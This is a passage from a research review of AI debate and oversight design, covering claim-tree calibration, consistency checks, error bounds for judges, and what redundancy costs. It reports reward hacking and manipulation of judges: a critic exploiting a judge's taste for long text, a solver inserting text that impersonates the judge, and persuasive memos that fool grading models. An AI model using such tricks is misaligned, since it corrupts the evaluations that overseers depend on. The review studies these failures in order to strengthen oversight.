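| Method | Software repair: gap / ranking | Office workflows: gap / ranking | Long skilled tasks: gap / ranking |
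|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once for a probability | 0.18 / 0.66 | 0.49 / 0.60 | 0.41 / 0.65 |
| Ask ten times, count the yes votes | 0.24 / 0.54 | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.45 / 0.60 |
| Use the probability of the agent's last action | 0.10 / 0.47 | 0.22 / 0.61 | 0.16 / 0.46 |
| Build a tree and multiply | 0.09 / 0.57 | 0.13 / 0.62 | 0.11 / 0.65 |

The tree gave much more realistic probabilities than asking once, but it was hardly better at distinguishing successes from failures, and it was worse on software repair. Asking ten times and counting votes did not meaningfully improve on asking once.

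Most of the gain came from the multiplication. When the model built the tree but then stated its overall confidence directly, the gap on a separate set of tasks was 0.35, compared with 0.38 for a model that had only been told to reason in that way. Scoring the leaves separately and multiplying the scores reduced the gap to 0.10. The gap also depended heavily on how the scores were combined. On one group of office tasks, it was 0.13 with multiplication, 0.28 with the lowest leaf score, and 0.51 with the average. Averaging can give a claim a high score when one subclaim is false and the others are true, even though the claim needs all of them to be true.

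Multiplying also lowers every estimate, which helps a model that is usually overconfident. King and colleagues tested how much of the tree's advantage remained after a simple correction for overconfidence, fitted on other tasks. For office workflows, the correction cut the gap from 0.49 to 0.16 for the single question and from 0.13 to 0.07 for the tree, so the tree was still better, but by much less.

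Confidence can fall too far. When GPT-5.6 Sol built the trees for the same workflows, its average confidence was 15%, while the agents succeeded 39% of the time. One possible reason is that some sibling subclaims depend on the same facts. If two leaves are each 90% likely and are always either both true or both false, both are true 90% of the time, but multiplying their probabilities gives 81%. In checks by three language models, 3% to 23% of sibling pairs overlapped or conflicted.

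One wrong leaf can also give a correct conclusion a low probability, as in the "all must be true" trees described earlier. In one case, an agent entered a value that the system rejected, then corrected it and finished the job. The tree recorded the rejection but not the correction, so one leaf got a probability of 10% and the estimate for the whole task was 8%. A person reading the tree could at least find that leaf and check what happened next. None of these errors was deliberate, and there was no opponent to point them out.

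Other tree systems make different choices, but nobody has compared those choices in a debate. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), a system for finding unstated limitations in scientific papers, keeps its branches from exchanging claims until a final panel review, so that early ideas don't crowd out later ones. This prevents copying but not mistakes that the branches share from the start. *ToE* (2026), a fact-checking system, splits a subclaim further only when its score seems unreliable, and can stop once the top claim's score has settled, though that score can still be wrong if all the evidence has the same flaw.

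### Does inconsistency reveal error?

Consistency checks don't need an answer key, so they can be used on decisions that people may be unable to grade. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested them on such decisions. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get better and then worse again over the years, which a record cannot do. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. The experiments involved no debate, and the models weren't trying to deceive anyone. The contradictions prove that something is wrong, but they don't show how often the models are wrong when their answers are consistent.

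When probabilities are inconsistent, one can calculate how much error this proves. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass and a 50% chance that it will fail. A common penalty, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the forecasts and the outcomes. If the bill passes, the penalty is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34. If it fails, the penalty is 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. Lowering both forecasts by ten points, to 60% and 40%, makes them consistent and reduces the penalty by 0.02 either way.

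The inconsistency therefore proves that the forecaster could have done slightly better without knowing more about the bill. Most of the penalty comes from not knowing the outcome. A forecaster who gives a bill a 99% chance of passing and a 1% chance of failing is perfectly consistent, but has a penalty of 1.96 if the bill fails.

King and colleagues found only a weak link between agreement and accuracy. They asked a model the same question ten times and treated its agreement with itself as a sign that it was right. On software repair, a successful attempt got more yes votes than a failed one only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Unanimous panels of different models can be wrong too, as Kohli's nine judges were. Answering the same question consistently is easier than answering related questions consistently, so sibling checks might reveal more, but these experiments didn't measure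 that.

Finding a contradiction also only helps if the judge gives it enough weight, and a debater's style can sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had two models accuse different suspects in detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon or logical fallacies. Across 369 participants, the rewrites moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points. The effect may be smaller for manipulation in general, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one model judge's verdict.

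Liu and colleagues did not test whether looking for contradictions protects judges from this manipulation. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of the judges to look for contradictions, then comparing how many in each half name the real culprit. Counting how many resisted the manipulation would not be enough, because the manipulated side sometimes accused the real culprit.

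## What does redundancy cost the judge, and where is it best spent?

Redundancy adds to the text the debaters write and the text the judge reads in one debate, and it sometimes increases the number of debates needed to catch a lie. These three amounts don't rise together, so measuring only one of them can understate the burden a design adds.

### The costs in one small tree

Take the tree of width 3 and depth 4 again, where a claim is true only if all its subclaims are true. Suppose the top claim is false, the proponent has hidden the lie as well as possible, and the opponent can only choose subclaims at random.

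With one decomposition per claim, the proponent lists three subclaims at each of four levels, or 12 per debate, and catching the lie takes up to 81 debates on average. Using three decompositions per claim raises the number of subclaims to 36 per debate. By the earlier calculation, the average is still at most 81 debates if every decomposition is valid, but it can rise to about 410 if some are invalid.

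| | One decomposition | Three, all valid | Three, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclaims written per debate | 12 | 36 | 36 |
| Subclaims the judge may read per debate | 1 to 12 | 1 to 36 | 1 to 36 |
| Average debates to catch a lie, at most | 81 | 81 | 410 |
| Subclaims written by then | 972 | 2,916 | about 14,800 |

The judge rules on only one leaf per debate. But the rules of Li and colleagues require each decomposition to be plainly valid, and if the judge is the one who confirms this, the judge has to read every subclaim on the list.

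The table also leaves out the extra rulings that an actual vote requires. In a single-path debate, the proponent loses as soon as the judge rules against the disputed leaf, and the other two decompositions can't outvote that ruling. To correct an honest mistake by majority, the judge needs a verdict on each decomposition. Following one subclaim from each of the three decompositions at every level takes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 rulings instead of one.

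### When another check does more harm than good

Each additional debate gives the judge another chance to catch a liar, but also another chance to make a mistake. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) derives bounds that account for both. In its setting, an AI system defends a fixed claim and a person checks details of the claim, rejecting it at the first failed check and accepting it after enough passes.

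Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person carries out a check correctly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes a false claim and always fails a true one. A false claim therefore passes one check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), and a true claim passes with probability at least c, provided the AI system always gives a usable answer. Over several checks, these bounds multiply. The checks don't have to be independent, as long as the limits q and c hold whatever happened earlier.

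In one example, q is 20%, while c starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points with each check, as it might for someone getting tired.

| Checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 6.4% |
| 11 | practically 0% | 19.9% |

If the designer tolerates 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections, any number of checks from 2 to 11 will do. If both errors are equally bad and half of all claims are true, three checks are best. The third check lowers the limit on false acceptances by 3.5 points and raises the limit on false rejections by 1.6. A fourth check lowers the limit on false acceptances by only 0.8 points and raises the limit on false rejections by 1.7, so it is worth adding only if accepting a false claim is at least 2.3 times as bad as rejecting a true one.

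A check is worth making only if it exposes a false claim more often than it rejects a true one because of a judge's mistake. In the small tree, a debate with one decomposition reaches the lie 1.2% of the time, so it is barely worth running if the judge gets 1% of leaves wrong. With three decompositions, a debate reaches the lie only 0.24% of the time in the worst case, so by these bounds even the first debate adds more error than it removes.

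Running more debates on the same decomposition doesn't solve the problem, because it takes 244 debates to lower the limit on false acceptances to 5%, and a true claim would survive all of them only 8.6% of the time.

The judge can fix most of this by rechecking only its rulings against the proponent. Suppose it makes two fresh rulings each time and counts the loss only if at least one of them agrees with the original. If the judge's errors are independent, a true claim then loses about one debate in 5,000 and has a 95% chance of surviving all 244. This takes about five extra rulings in total, compared with 488 extra if the judge ruled three times on every leaf. The judge still catches lies almost as often as before.

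Confirmation doesn't help much when each check is hard to carry out and reveals little. Zhang and colleagues describe an organizer who reviews a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organizer checks requirements at random and is right 90% of the time. To limit false acceptances to 5%, the organizer must require 332 passed checks, and a correct schedule has practically no chance of passing them all. If only a fifth of the checks are random and the rest follow up on the conversation, the number rises to 1,663. An organizer who made no mistakes would only need to check all 100 requirements once.

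Splitting a fixed amount of effort among more checks can also make each one less reliable. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the product of two 20 × 20 matrices with the same total effort. Redoing the whole multiplication correctly would catch any error, but they assume that a person gets it right only 93.8% of the time. A wrong product could therefore be accepted up to 6.2% of the time, above their target of 5%. Five quick random tests lower that limit to 3.3%, and a correct product still passes at least 91.1% of the time. Four tests catch too few errors, and six reject too many correct products. These figures depend on assumptions about mental effort that nobody has tested on people. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would also meet the target.

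A language model that questions answers can fail to accept true ones more often than false ones. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of true answers and 15% of false ones without a revision. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted only 25% of true answers and 32% of false ones. The difference on the harder questions could be chance, but there is no sign that the questioning helped there.

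### More text gives the judge more to get wrong

Longer arguments can also change how well the judge checks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticize solutions. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It ruled eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of rulings in its favor, and the critic received the rest.

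In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized any excess. Training behaved similarly at all three limits. Solution accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training without a critic and 77.3% for training on the correct answers.

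The limits stopped the critic from dominating the game, but they also left it less room to explain a subtle error. When allowed 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game.

A word limit would also make it harder to offer several decompositions. Three decompositions that share 150 words get 50 words each, which risks the kind of ambiguity seen in the early debates about physics. Giving each one 150 words triples what the judge might read. Breaking the text into smaller pieces doesn't make it safe. When the researchers had the solver write short numbered steps without a critic, accuracy peaked at a lower level and the solver eventually exploited the judge more severely than with ordinary solutions.

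Other judges also favor longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested three judge models on 50 pairs of answers in which the longer version added detail but no new facts. The models favored the longer version on balance, although they usually detected when a shortened answer was incomplete. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) added harmless padding to answers and found that it biased stronger judges less but still affected them. The measured bias was 0.55 for a small Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models.

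A judge may also check less when there is more argument to read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reviews how judges reached their correct verdicts. In one pairing of models, the judge had verified the answer in 82% of these cases when only one side argued, but in 31% when a critic joined. In three of the other four pairings, judges verified the answer in more than 90% of these cases with a critic present.

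The number of decisions a judge makes in one reading matters, as well as the number of words it reads. *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026) compared how Claude Opus 4.8 and lawyers graded legal work against a list of criteria. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was about 0.67 when the model graded four criteria at a time and 0.69 with twelve, but fell to 0.54 with twenty. If the same limits applied to debates, this judge could handle 12 subclaims in one reading but not 36. Short subclaims may be easier to judge than criteria about long contracts, though.

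Dividing the work solved this problem where more computation did not. On a research task with 116 criteria, agreement was 0.60 when one call to the model decided everything, even with a larger budget, and 0.79 when the criteria were spread over separate calls. Very small groups of criteria can be wasteful, because each call rereads the whole submission. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, groups of 32 criteria reached 0.86, compared with 0.73 for one criterion per call, and used about one twenty-third as much input text.

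### Four ways to spend the same effort

Suppose the proponent in the small tree can write 972 subclaims, enough for 81 debates with one decomposition per claim. The table shows how likely the debates are to catch a well-hidden lie, depending on how the designer allocates them. Figures in brackets are for the worst case, where a decomposition of a false claim can be sound.

| Use of effort | Debates | Chance of catching a lie | Error it mainly reduces |
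|---|---|---|---|
| No redundancy | 81 | 63% | none |
| Repeat a ruling that goes against the proponent | 81 | 63% | momentary slips by the judge |
| Three decompositions at every level | 27 | 28% (6%) | honest mistakes, if the judge follows all three |
| Three decompositions at one disputed level | 54 | 49% (36%) | honest mistakes at that level |
| Nine pieces of evidence at every level, any five sufficient | 27 | 93% | hidden lies |

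Against a hidden lie, then, extra decompositions are worse than simply holding more debates. Only the wider margin of evidence is better.

**Repeating the judge's decision** corrects errors that vary between rulings. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the majority of three runs of a language model agreed with human judgments more often than a single run did on average. Additional runs soon help less. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about three verdicts, and 95% took eleven. These figures measure only how stable the judge's verdict is, since the majority can also be wrong.

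Asking a judge the same question repeatedly does little to correct its settled misconceptions. When Yang and colleagues asked the same judge model for several verdicts, the errors had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for small Qwen3 judges and about 0.7 for MiniMax judges. By the formula for effective votes, five verdicts are equivalent to about 1.05 independent ones for the Qwen3 judges and roughly 1.3 for the MiniMax judges.

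*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared judge models with people on 23 pairs of AI systems. People settled on a preferred system in every pair within 100 votes. At every sample size tested, Claude Opus 5.5 failed to recover the human preference on eight pairs, and GPT-6 Luna failed on sixteen.

In the DeepMind experiment, eight rulings per answer also did not protect the judge when there was no critic. The solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training.

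**Adding decompositions at every level** takes more work than any other use of redundancy, and how much it helps depends on where the honest mistakes are. Suppose the top claim is true, its decomposition fails 10% of the time, and each decomposition below it fails 1% of the time, all independently. With one decomposition at each level, the claim loses 12.7% of the time. If the judge follows three decompositions of the top claim and takes the majority, this falls to 4.4% and takes three rulings and 36 subclaims. Doing the same at every level lowers it only to 2.8%, but takes 81 rulings and 360 subclaims.

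Breaking questions down further can also introduce mistakes. Akinwande and colleagues had models split each grading criterion into two to four smaller checks. Splitting raised Sonnet 4.6's agreement with experts by 0.118 on research criteria that split naturally, but it lowered agreement for most other combinations of judge and dataset, including the legal and clinical ones.

**Adding decompositions only where the debaters disagree** avoids most of that extra work. In the last example, the judge gets most of the benefit by voting only on the doubtful decomposition at the top. Akinwande and colleagues similarly found that, on the research criteria, repeating every verdict and taking a majority raised agreement by 0.011, while using two opposed graders and re-examining only the points they disputed raised it by 0.040. In a different setting, *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*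 (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) directed human checks to the tasks where AI predictions were hardest to correct. In the better case, this took 22.7% fewer human labels than spreading the checks evenly, with the same accuracy.

These gains were all measured without an adversary. Akinwande and colleagues also tested Opus 4.8 as a judge after a model wrote memos arguing that a piece of legal work met every criterion. The memos raised the share of unmet criteria the judge accepted from 33% to 51%. Splitting the work into small groups reduced that share to 40%, and adding a majority vote among three skeptical judges reduced it to 37%. Adding an opponent who argued against each criterion reduced it to 16%.

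An attacker that could revise its memo over five rounds got the judge with an opponent to accept 39% of unmet criteria at least once, compared with 58% for the method that re-examined only disputed points. But the judge with an opponent also wrongly rejected 24% to 31% of the criteria that the work met.

Adding decompositions only at disputed points also requires an opponent who knows what to dispute. If neither debater can locate the flaw, the extra decompositions may go to a sound part of the argument. A dishonest opponent could dispute sound decompositions just to make the proponent write more.

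Lies are easier to catch when the proponent must offer more evidence than the claim needs. If the proponent claims nine pieces of evidence and any five are enough, each level has a sensitivity of 1.8. Over four levels, a debate then catches a lie at least once in 10.5 runs on average, and the proponent still writes 36 subclaims, the same number as with three decompositions of three.

The margin also helps an honest proponent deal with doubtful evidence. In a single-path debate, good evidence can't make up for a bad piece the opponent chooses, but the proponent can admit in advance that the piece is bad. Conceding one piece in nine raises the sensitivity only to 2. If the proponent did this at every level, a debate would still catch a lie in at least one run in 16.

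A wide margin at only one level helps much less. With nine pieces of evidence at one level and three essential subclaims at each of the others, 972 subclaims are enough for 54 debates. These catch a lie 67% of the time, only slightly more than the 63% without redundancy, because a liar can still hide the flaw in the other three levels.
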